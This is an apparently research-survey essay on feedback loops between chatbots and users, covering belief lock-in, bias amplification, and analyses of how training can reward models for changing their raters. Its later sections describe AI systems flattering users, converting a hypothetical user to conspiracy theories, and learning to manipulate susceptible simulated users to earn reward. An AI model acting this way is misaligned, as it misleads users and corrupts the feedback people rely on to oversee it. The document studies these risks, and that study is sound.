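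The saving has a drawback, because the program protects only what the developer names. Its reference data contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs. A developer who protected connected paragraphs but not dry humour could lose the humour faster than before. The method also worked less well on text. World news was supposed to stay at 15% of GPT-2's output but ended at 14% when reference data made up 90% of the training data.

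### Models that learn from one another's output

Developers rarely control all the model-written text their models learn from, because much of it comes from other companies' chatbots. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* analyses two models that train on real data, their own output and each other's, including outputs that users have picked. In this analysis, the users' tastes are fixed but may conflict.

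More human selection brings a single model's output closer to what its users want, but it can do the opposite when two models train on each other's output. In one experiment, users of the first image model liked warm colours and users of the second liked cool ones. A colour formula again stood in for the users. Each model trained on 8,000 images per round, half real and half picked. The researchers then added 2,000 picked images to the first model's training data. When at most 30% of its synthetic images came from the other model, the addition made its pictures warmer, as its users wanted. When the share was higher, the same addition made its users less satisfied, because it brought in more images from the other model, whose users had the opposite taste.

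The extra images also reduced the share of real photographs from 50% to 40%, which could itself have affected the results. But the share fell equally in every version of the experiment, so it doesn't explain why more selection helped in some and hurt in others.

The paper also gives an algebraic example in which users' picks point in the right direction and the result still gets worse. This example is less convincing than the image experiment because, if its two models retrain in turn, one kind of deviation grows by a factor of about 1.6 each round. Training would then move away from the stable point the example describes.

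In a test with small language models, one model summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts. Neither got much better or worse at its own task when they trained entirely on each other's data. The paper proves that when both models get enough real data, the pair settles at a single stable point. The distance between that point and what users would get with real data alone grows at most in proportion to the share of synthetic data.

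*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the analysis to networks of many models but leaves out human selection. Even when each model has its own source of real data, training on the others' output makes the models more alike. If chatbots behave the same way, a rater who switches to a competitor will find much the same style there and have less chance to compare it with anything else.

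## What happens when a model and its users learn beliefs from each other

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model and its users can become locked into a false belief even while evidence against it keeps arriving. Such evidence ought to slow the loop, since beliefs can be tested in a way that a taste for bullet points can't. If a gardener is wrong that coffee grounds keep slugs off lettuce, she should eventually find out by trying them and counting the holes in the leaves.

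### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the gardener tries coffee grounds on one bed, finds slightly less slug damage and tells a chatbot about it. The developer trains the next version on conversations like hers. When she asks about slugs the following spring, the chatbot recommends coffee grounds, partly because of what she and other users wrote. She takes this as a second opinion, becomes more confident and says so. The developer then uses her firmer statement in the next round of training as if it were new evidence, although nobody has tested another bed.

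Users treat the model as an independent source even though it has learned from them, and developers train it on users' views as if the model hadn't shaped those views. Both groups could correct this mistake by discounting their own earlier influence, but users can't see the training data, and developers can't tell which of a user's beliefs came from a chatbot.

Qiu and colleagues turn this into a mathematical model. A group of $N$ agents estimates an unknown number, such as the percentage of slug damage that coffee grounds prevent. At every step, each agent takes a noisy measurement of its own and hears what some of the others believe. The agents express confidence as precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate, so four independent measurements have four times the precision of one. Each agent's claimed precision follows the rule

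$$q_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + W q_t$$

Here $p_{t+1}$ is the precision of an agent's own measurements so far, $q_t$ lists the precision each agent claimed at the previous step, and $W$ is the trust matrix. An entry of 0 in $W$ means one agent ignores another, 1 means it accepts the other's claimed precision in full, and 0.1 means it divides that precision by ten. The estimates are averages weighted by the same precisions.

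For one model and three users who never talk to one another, the matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row holds the model's trust in each user, $\lambda_1$, and the first column holds each user's trust in the model, $\lambda_2$. With $N-1$ users, the matrix has the same pattern but $N$ rows and columns.

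### One model and a hundred users

A belief takes two steps to travel from the users to the model and back. On the way in, the model adds up the confidence of $N-1$ users, each multiplied by $\lambda_1$. On the way back, each user multiplies the total by $\lambda_2$. A round trip therefore multiplies confidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$, and the threshold for lock-in is

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1$$

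With 100 users and one model, $N$ is 101. If both kinds of trust are 0.1, the product is $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, which is exactly 1.

| Trust in each direction | Product | Claimed confidence | Shared estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | Grows in step with the evidence | Approaches the truth |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | Grows faster than the evidence | Still approaches the truth |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | Grows by about 21% every round trip | Settles on a false value |

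Below the threshold, each measurement adds less to users' beliefs every time the model passes it back to them. Old and new measurements end up counting about equally, so the errors average out. Above the threshold, each measurement adds more every time, so the oldest ones, which have come back most often, count most. With trust at 0.11, the measurements from any two steps eventually count 1.21 times as much as those from the next two. The first 20 steps then supply 85% of the final estimate and the first 50 supply 99%, however many measurements follow. Users keep checking their own gardens, but the precision of those checks grows linearly while the confidence coming back from the model grows exponentially, so what they see hardly affects what they believe.

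Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations with a product of 1.1, and all of them converged on a false value with high confidence. As printed, their theorem is that users' private estimates go wrong. That can't be right, because a private estimate is an average of one user's own measurements and always approaches the truth. The proof is about the combined beliefs instead.

The theorem also doesn't specify how wrong the group will be, and a belief that is false in the theorem's sense can be very nearly true. In the example with trust at 0.11, if only the users take measurements, the final estimate is about as accurate as a plain average of 2,100 measurements, or 21 per user. Its typical error is about 2% of the error in a single measurement. Even with trust at 0.5 in both directions, the final estimate is as accurate as an average of about two measurements per user.

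But that assumes the users' errors are independent. Suppose the first spring was dry and slugs were scarce everywhere, so most early trials made coffee grounds look effective. A few wet springs would correct a plain average, but the locked-in estimate would hardly move. The serious risk is that early evidence misleads most people in the same direction and later evidence comes too late to change the estimate much.

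Nobody knows whether real chatbots are past the threshold, because nobody has measured either kind of trust. Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, and with hundreds of millions of users, a tiny amount of trust would meet it. They also note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If a model divides a fixed total trust $c$ among its users, $\lambda_1$ is $c/(N-1)$ and the product is $c\lambda_2$, however many users there are. If $c$ is 1, lock-in would require users to trust the model more than their own evidence.

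The condition is much stricter for a personalised chatbot with a single user. Trust of 0.1 in each direction is no longer enough, because the condition becomes $\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$, which requires at least one side to trust the other more than itself. That is possible, for instance with a flattering model and a very trusting user. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, but under this condition the small ones are harder to form.

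Personalisation may keep people different from one another, but it doesn't make any of them more accurate. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 authors who wrote with a model's help. Linguistic diversity after 200 steps was 0.171 when the model adapted to each author, compared with 0.057 when it adapted to the whole population.

### Why the speed of retraining matters

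Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, analyse a related loop without growing confidence. Each person receives one noisy signal at the start. From then on, people average the beliefs of those around them with the AI's output, $a$, which follows

$$a(t+1) = \rho\, a(t) + (1-\rho)\, m(t)$$

where $m(t)$ is a weighted average of everyone's current beliefs and $\rho$ is the share of its old output that the AI keeps. A low $\rho$ means fast updating. Everyone ends up with the same belief, and the question is whether it is closer to the average of the original signals than the belief they would have reached without AI.

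The effect on how well people learn depends on how quickly the AI updates. People listen mostly to their own group, so the majority's signals already count for too much, and an AI that updates quickly feeds this imbalance back to everyone. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates slowly enough, there is a range of training weights that improves learning across all the social networks and patterns of AI use a developer might plausibly face, but that no such range exists if it updates too fast.

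In a simple case, everyone gives the AI's output a weight $\beta$, and the AI keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its old output at each step. The AI's first output then makes up $\beta/(\beta + 1 - \rho)$ of the final belief. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that share is 91% when $\rho$ is 0.99 and 10% when $\rho$ is 0.1. The AI learned its first output from people it had not yet influenced, so an AI that updates slowly mostly preserves their independent judgements.

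But updating slowly has no downside in this model, because no new evidence arrives after the start. A real chatbot that hardly ever updated would soon be out of date. The paper's other remedy, using several local systems that are each trained on people who know about a particular topic, improves learning even with fast updating. Replacing those systems with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

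### A hundred agents played by a model

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and an authority they could consult. They discussed four questions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, including whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority read the group's beliefs and gave its own view, and the simulated people then updated theirs. A larger model scored each belief on a scale from 0 to 1, with opposite extremes at the two ends.

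On all four questions, the group converged near one end, at about 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions about Ginsburg began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost everyone was at about 0.9. The same pattern appeared in eight runs.

The instructions probably caused some of this. They told the agents that the authority had expertise, and required them to take an unambiguous stance without calling the issue complex. They also told the authority to choose one of the existing beliefs, which made compromise difficult. The authority read the beliefs in its prompt, so no model was retrained, and no one received outside evidence that could have changed their mind. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is simplified and that a test of lock-in would need new evidence.

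Groups of only models may also converge more readily than groups that include people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants revised one another's stories. Groups of models lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and models kept a better balance of creativity and diversity. The paper also cites preliminary evidence that opinions were less polarised in mixed groups, which could mean either that people became more moderate or that they converged on one view.

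### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public dataset of 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users on a site that gave people access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models for about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated because each opened with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others.

They then had a language model list the concepts in each conversation and arranged about 5.4 million of them in a hierarchy, with specific concepts at the bottom and broad clusters at the top. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. To measure the diversity of a set of concepts, the researchers take random pairs and find the smallest cluster that contains both members of each pair:

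$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\left[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\right]}{\log |T|}$$

Here $|T|$ is the size of the whole hierarchy and $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of the smallest cluster containing concepts $u$ and $v$. In a hierarchy of a million entries, diversity is 1 if the smallest cluster containing each pair is the whole hierarchy, 0.5 if that cluster has a thousand entries for every pair, and 0 if all the concepts are the same.

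Qiu and colleagues tested whether users' messages became less diverse over the year, and whether the trend in diversity turned downward when the site switched to a new version of a model. They had usable data for three switches.

| Test | Main measure | Five other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trend with GPT-4 | Fell | Also downward |
| Trend with GPT-3.5 | Rose | Rose on two, fell on two, unclear on one |
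| Switch to GPT-3.5 of June 2023 | Turned down | Also turned down |
| Switch to GPT-3.5 of January 2024 | Turned down | Clearly down on one, up on one, weak on three |
| Switch to GPT-4 of January 2024 | Turned down | Also turned down |

The abstract describes sudden drops in diversity, but the researchers tested for a sudden change in the slope of the trend, which is less dramatic. They show these changes in graphs, without a table of their sizes, but give figures for a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, which compares each user's messages before and after updates. Diversity was lower after an update on all six measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only two, where it was about 0.1 per update, apparently in standard deviations. On the main measure, which covered 181 users, the effect was of similar relative size but less certain ($p = 0.07$).

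Diversity also rose in some cases. It trended upward with GPT-3.5, and less active users tended to raise a wider range of concepts the more they used the site, while heavy users raised a narrower range. Qiu and colleagues suggest that new users discover more uses for a chatbot, and that people who find it unhelpful stop using it. Both effects would increase measured diversity without changing anyone's beliefs.

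### Other explanations for the fall in diversity

The mix of users may have changed. If people with narrow interests joined the site around the time of an update, diversity would fall even if nobody's views had shifted. The analysis of individual users addresses this objection well because it follows the same people over time, but its results are the weakest.

The same people may have started using the site for other purposes. Willison (2024) quotes a *Washington Post* analysis of 458 randomly chosen WildChat queries, of which 21% were creative writing and role-play, 18% were homework help and 7% were coding. Homework covers many subjects, including history and religion. It largely stops in the summer, soon after OpenAI released the June version of GPT-3.5. The individual analysis controls for a steady trend over time, but not for school terms or the purpose of each conversation. School holidays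 don't explain the results for the January versions as easily.

Such shifts in use matter more because repetition strongly affects the diversity measure. If 1% of pairs in a hierarchy of a million entries are identical and the rest are unrelated, diversity is only 0.33. It falls to 0.28 if identical pairs increase to 2%. A few people who keep returning to one role-play scenario could therefore lower diversity noticeably, and the filter for automated use would miss their messages if the openings varied.

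Even if the updates did reduce diversity, they may not have done so by feeding users' beliefs back to them. A new version can differ from the old one in its knowledge, its style and what it refuses to discuss, and any of these could change what people ask about. In addition, WildChat records the subjects people raise, and someone can ask about abortion law without saying what they think of it. A narrower range of subjects may be an early sign of lock-in, as the researchers propose, but it doesn't show that users hold a false belief that resists evidence.

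Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and recommend randomised experiments. They suggest that chatbot developers are best placed to run these experiments, but that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

### A biased network and the people who learn from it

The best experimental evidence on learning in both directions comes from much simpler judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot trained an AI on people's answers and then tested its effect on new people. First, 50 participants each saw 100 groups of faces for half a second per group and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 answers then answered "more sad"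 for 65% of new groups.

Another 50 people did the task alone and then with the network. When they worked alone, 49.9% of their answers were "more sad". With the network, the share rose to 50.7% in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's response to the same group of faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying its answers.

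The researchers used further groups of 50 to test whether the network's answers or the "AI" label mattered more. Some participants saw answers from people who had studied the first group's judgements, and the labels were sometimes swapped.

| Whose answers participants saw | What participants were told | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | An AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
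| The network's | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Other people's | An AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Other people's | A person | No significant change | No significant change |

Both mattered. The network amplified the bias, and people learned more from answers they believed came from an AI. The second finding somewhat supports the assumption that users treat a model as an authority.

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a bias of 3 percentage points, its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If 53% of the labels are "more sad" and nothing in the pictures predicts the label, always answering "more sad" is the most accurate strategy. RLHF can likewise turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

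In this experiment, a model trained on people's judgements changed the judgements of new people who saw its output. Those changed judgements were not used to train a second model, and the first participants had no exposure to the model. The experiment therefore shows how a human bias can enter a model and return stronger, but not whether the bias would keep growing if the loop continued.

The paper's other experiments cover fewer steps. In one, the researchers programmed the algorithms by hand, so the algorithms had not learned from people. Participants estimated the percentage of moving dots travelling to the right. After working with an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points on average, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 at the start. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate algorithm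 had influenced them more, although the two effects were about equally strong.

Another experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator that produced a White man 85% of the time when asked for a photo of a financial manager. Participants picked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing such images. They picked a White man 32% of the time before and 38% after, while a control group who saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. The experiment tested a real product's effect on people, but nobody retrained the generator on their choices.

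Glickman and Sharot repeated several of these results themselves, but no independent replication seems to have appeared. They leave open whether the bias lasts. In the first task, people working alone answered "more sad" 57% of the time in the first block but only 52% afterwards, so practice seems to reduce this bias. A bias learned from the network might also fade once people stop using it.

A 2026 commentary, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, describes a similar danger in hiring. It cites experiments in which participants working with a moderately biased AI system favoured the same racial groups as the system, almost as strongly. The commentary concludes that such decisions become training data and that biases grow with each generation of models. The experiments do show people adopting a system's preferences, but the growth over generations is a prediction.

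Extending the face experiment would test that prediction. The people who worked with the first network answered "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, about twice as far from the correct 50% as the original participants. Researchers could train a second network on those answers, test its effect on new people and repeat the process for several rounds. They would also need one group to wait a few weeks before giving the judgements used for training, because a bias that fades by then would not reach the next model.

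## Whether training rewards a model for changing its raters

The network in the face experiment made people more likely to answer "more sad", but it received no reward for this because its training had already ended. Other kinds of training can reward a model for changing the people who judge it, and further rounds of training will then strengthen the behaviour that causes the change.

### By-products and selected influence

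To tell the two cases apart, we can ask whether training would still favour a behaviour if raters could never change. Suppose a chatbot uses bullet points because raters already like them, and its readers then come to like them even more. Training would have favoured bullet points anyway, so the change in taste is a by-product. Now suppose a chatbot spends its first few conversations persuading a user that only short answers can be trusted, and then gets high ratings for short answers. If the user's taste couldn't change, the persuasion wouldn't raise the ratings, so training can favour it only because of its effect on the user.

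When a model's influence on its raters itself earns reward, a developer who removes the influence lowers the model's score, and further training will tend to bring it back. Influence that is only a by-product may be easier to remove, because some other answer may earn the same reward without it.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a recommender system that scores well when it correctly predicts what users will click. Its score can rise because its predictions improve or because its users become more predictable. Users become more predictable if the system changes what they like or drives away the people who are hard to predict. A chatbot's pool of raters can change in the same way. If people who dislike flattery stop using it, the remaining ratings favour flattery more, even though nobody has changed their mind.

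The paper calls an incentive present whenever a behaviour would raise the system's score. The incentive is hidden if the system wouldn't learn the behaviour even with unlimited data and capacity, and revealed if it would. So even when influencing people in some way would raise a model's score, the model may not learn to do it until a developer changes the training method.

### A decision process in which the person can change

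Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process. A system in some state takes an action, which earns a reward and affects the next state, and the rule that assigns rewards never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption of a fixed rule. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

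$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of possible states of the outside world, and $A$ is the set of actions. Each $\theta$ in $\Theta$ is a cognitive state of the person, which includes anything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. A person in cognitive state $\theta$ judges actions by the reward function $R_\theta$. Finally, $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ changes the world from $s$ to $s'$ and the person from $\theta$ to $\theta'$.

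In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave them out. If it shows them, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he returns to his original views. The original Bob rates each step with conspiracy theories at −100 and each step without them at +10. The converted Bob rates them at +100 and −100. Over three steps, the totals are:

| Who rates the three steps | No conspiracy theories | Conspiracy theories throughout |
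|---|---|---|
| The original Bob | +30 | −300 |
| The converted Bob | −300 | +300 |
| Bob as he is at the start of each step | +30 | +100 |

The original Bob and the converted Bob disagree completely about what the system should do. A system that collects Bob's ratings as it goes along earns the totals in the last row. If it converts him, it loses 100 on the first step, while the original Bob is still rating, and gains 100 on each later step, so it earns more than it would by serving him as he was.

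A harsher rating from the original Bob wouldn't necessarily remove the incentive to convert him. If he rated the first exposure at −1,000, converting him would still earn more from 13 steps onwards. And if he may exaggerate his ratings to protect his views, the converted Bob may do the same, so there is no obvious limit to the exaggeration.

A more basic problem is that adding together ratings from two versions of a person assumes that both use the same scale. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced version of the same person rates them at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer inaction by the same margin, but the influenced one rates each option 20 points higher. Over many steps, the system therefore gets far more reward by influencing the person, against the wishes of both versions.

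### How far ahead training looks

The horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up rewards. Leaving Bob alone earns more reward when the horizon is one or two steps, but converting him earns more when it is three or longer. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple cases in which the person can change only once. If the changed person gives higher ratings on average than the unchanged one ever would, influencing the person becomes the best strategy once the horizon is long enough.

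RLHF for chatbots usually rewards each answer separately. An answer gets no extra reward for making a user easier to please next month, which removes one reason to cause lasting change. But the rater reads the answer before judging it, so the answer has already influenced the person who judges it. If the converted Bob is the judge, a single step of conspiracy theories gets a reward of +100, while a step without them gets only +10 from the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this case, though they admit that applying the idea of a preference change to one answer is a stretch.

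What training rewards also depends on the form of the rating. When raters compare two answers side by side, an answer that puts them in a generous mood helps both answers. To be preferred, it has to shift their judgement in its own favour, for instance by sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts. When raters give a thumbs-up to a single answer, putting them in a good mood is enough to earn it.

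Training over whole conversations, or on whether users come back, can reward a model for changing users in lasting ways. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew more attached to their chatbots but felt less understood by them each week, and the month of use did not discernibly benefit their psychological or social health. A developer who trained on return visits could therefore reward attachment that doesn't help users. Attachment was highest with moderately warm versions, so a model trained this way might not seem unusually friendly.

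Shortening the horizon isn't always safer, though. Clickbait gets immediate clicks but erodes trust over time, so a recommender system that only counts the next click will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to include the loss of trust may also be long enough for the system to learn that addicting users increases its reward. In one invented example, influence increases reward only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A developer therefore can't find a safe horizon without knowing which kinds of influence are possible and at which horizons each one increases reward.

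### How short-sighted training can select for lasting change

A system that never plans beyond its next action can still behave as if it were planning further ahead. This can happen when a developer trains it to choose items by a predicted long-term result, such as total viewing time in a session, and keeps retraining the prediction model on new data.

Suppose a service shows Bob content in sessions of three steps. At each step, it predicts the total reward each option would bring from that step to the end of the session, and picks the option with the highest prediction. At first it avoids conspiracy theories, except for a few it shows at random to collect data.

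In the first round of data, when the service randomly shows a conspiracy theory at the start of a session, Bob rates it −100 and is converted. The service then returns to ordinary content, which the converted Bob rates −100 before he reverts to his old self and rates the next item +10. The total is −190, compared with +30 for an ordinary session, so the service learns not to show conspiracy theories to the original Bob. But sometimes it happens to show two in a row. With Bob already converted and two steps left, a second conspiracy theory followed by ordinary content totals 0 (100 − 100), while switching back at once totals −90 (−100 + 10). The service therefore learns to keep showing conspiracy theories to Bob once he is converted.

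As a result, in the next round of data, when the service randomly shows a conspiracy theory first, it then shows more of them, and the session earns −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. This is more than +30, so after the second retraining the service starts converting Bob at the beginning of each session.

Carroll and colleagues prove that this cycle is equivalent to a standard reinforcement learning method, which reaches the best long-term strategy if the predictions are accurate enough. In practice, predictions are noisy and audiences keep changing, so the effect could be much weaker. The effect also depends on what the service predicts. If it predicted only Bob's next rating, it would never start converting the original Bob, although it would still give a converted Bob the content he now prefers.

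Selection between several systems can have a similar effect. Krueger and colleagues studied population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, the program replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies the copies' settings. Even if each learner is trained only to maximize its immediate score, one that happens to make its future task easier will score better by the end of the interval, and the program will copy it.

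One test of this used a task in which a learner predicts two random numbers. The best prediction for both is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict next time. Learners trained the ordinary way didn't use this trick, but adding population-based training often produced learners that did. In a simulated news service, population-based training also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, solved the problem in the simple task but not in the news simulation.

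These were toy environments, and the researchers built the possibility of influence into them. But chatbot companies can easily set up the same kind of selection. If a company tests several versions for a month each and keeps the one with the most returning users, it may pick a version because of how it changed people, even if it trained each version only on single answers.

### Evidence that influence earns higher ratings

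Flattery is the best-tested case. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 leading models with people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In one example reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that the lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the missing bins unfortunate.

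Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total. A single interaction with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The 2025 preprint of the paper gives detailed results for the experiment with live conversations:

| Participants' rating | Effect of flattery, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
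| How right they felt they were | +1.06 | 0.81 to 1.30 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.51 | −0.78 to −0.25 |
| Quality of the response | +0.38 | 0.20 to 0.56 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.51 | 0.26 to 0.76 |

So the same answers changed people's judgement of themselves and earned higher ratings. A developer training on quality ratings or return visits would reward the flattering model. But the return figure measures what people said they would do, which may differ from what they did.

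Flattery may have earned higher ratings in the experiment because people enjoy hearing that they were right, or because it convinced them and they then saw nothing wrong with the answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and both could be true. If enjoyment alone explains the ratings, training would favour flattery even if it never convinced anyone, and the extra conviction would be a by-product. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary how convincing the praise is while keeping it equally pleasant.

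Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate the users who were susceptible. This is more direct evidence that training can reward manipulation, because the behaviour emerged during training on the feedback. But simulated users may be easier to manipulate than people, or may respond to different tactics. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 suggests that feedback from real users may push a model in a similar direction.

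Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models from different companies, released from 2023 to 2025, on their relationship-building behavior toward users. Scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a scale from 1 to 10. Training that selects for attachment would produce such a trend, but so would companies deliberately making their chatbots friendlier.

### Which of a person's preferences to serve

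If a person's preferences can change, a developer has to decide which ones count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table shows the effect each would have on Bob over three or more steps, and on Derek, who longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. An AI assistant can either encourage Derek to write or leave him alone.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek |
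|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step, added up | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The person's at the end, for every step | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial | The person's at the start, for every step | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
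| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The current person's, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged | One version's, chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version's, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

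People often judge an experience best in hindsight, which is a reason to evaluate a system by their final preferences. But this standard gives the system the most freedom to manipulate people, because it can shape the preferences they use to judge it. For example, someone whom a chatbot has flattered into feeling blameless would probably approve of the conversation.

Serving initial preferences can keep people from changing, even though it seems safer. A developer does something like this by fitting a reward model once and then training against it for a long time. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that encourages unhealthy patterns of thought because its user, Charlie, initially endorses them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Refitting the reward model every year might not help, since a person whose preferences the system has preserved will express the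 same ones again. The objective can also change people, as it does Derek, whose ambition to write leads him into a life he dislikes.

A developer could instead serve the preferences Charlie would have on reflection, with full information and a calm mind. This is a version of the privileged objective, and philosophers have long proposed ideal observers of this kind as a standard. No rater can ever be in that state, so someone has to guess what the ideal Charlie would say. Mill's and Elster's tests for acquired preferences might inform the guess, but it would still be a guess.

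The two objectives that protect both Bob and Derek do so by doing nothing, which also has a drawback. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. She doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, so any objective based only on ratings must either convert Bob or leave Diana on the couch. A developer who wants to treat them differently needs a basis other than the ratings.

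People often use a tutor or a therapist to change, so banning all influence would rule out much of what makes an AI tutor useful. Krueger and colleagues want to remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences, which is different from giving it an incentive to keep them fixed. A user should still be able to change their mind when a chatbot gives a good argument.

The last objective in the table, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, tries to allow such changes without deciding which version of a person is right. A strategy $\pi$ is acceptable only if every version that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as inaction:

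$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right] \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the strategy of always doing nothing. Among the acceptable strategies, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making things worse for another. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst. The system may then encourage either career, even though the future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better.

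Under the rule, even versions of a person that only manipulation could produce can veto a strategy. Suppose a chatbot could convince a mother that honey is the best cure for her baby's cough and that warnings against it are dangerous. That version of her would reject a strategy of telling her about botulism, so the rule could forbid a true and useful warning. The rule therefore allows less help from a system that has more ways to mislead people.

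It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a chatbot. It could mean refusing to answer, giving a plain answer or not existing, and each would give a different estimate of how the person would have developed without influence. Social media researchers face the same problem and often treat a chronological feed as neutral. Chatbots have no equally obvious baseline, so developers would have to choose one before they could measure how much a model has changed its raters.

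## How to collect feedback that stays independent of the model

A developer can't observe what its raters would have chosen if chatbots didn't exist, but it controls who the raters are, when they see a model's answer, what software they have open and which texts they compare.

Raters can lose independence because an answer sways them while they rate it, because earlier exposure to AI outputs has changed their opinions or taste, or because they copy a chatbot's verdict. Few methods help with all three. The table leaves out warnings about a model's bias, which did not reduce the shift in opinion in the autocomplete experiments.

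| Method | Sway while rating | Changed opinions or taste | Copied verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording the rater's own answer first | Partly | No | No |
| Repeating the verdict later | A little | No | No |
| Low-exposure raters | No | Mostly | Partly |
| Domain experts | Partly | Unclear | No |
| Blocking and detecting chatbot use | No | No | Partly |
| Matching or controlling style | Partly | Only for measured features | Partly |
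| Checking outcomes | Where a check exists | Where a check exists | Where a check exists |
| Judgements from before 2022 | No | Yes | Yes |

### Saving the first judgement

People who see AI advice tend to move towards it, so it helps to record their answer before showing them any advice. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a preference dataset about AI agents that handle private information, follows this order. Annotators read a scenario and two possible agent actions, marked what each action leaked or left out, chose the better one and typed a reason. The software then showed them an AI-written comparison, which listed the information in each action without judging it, and they could revise their answers. The dataset contains 3,516 annotations of 1,350 pairs, so the procedure is practical with paid raters.

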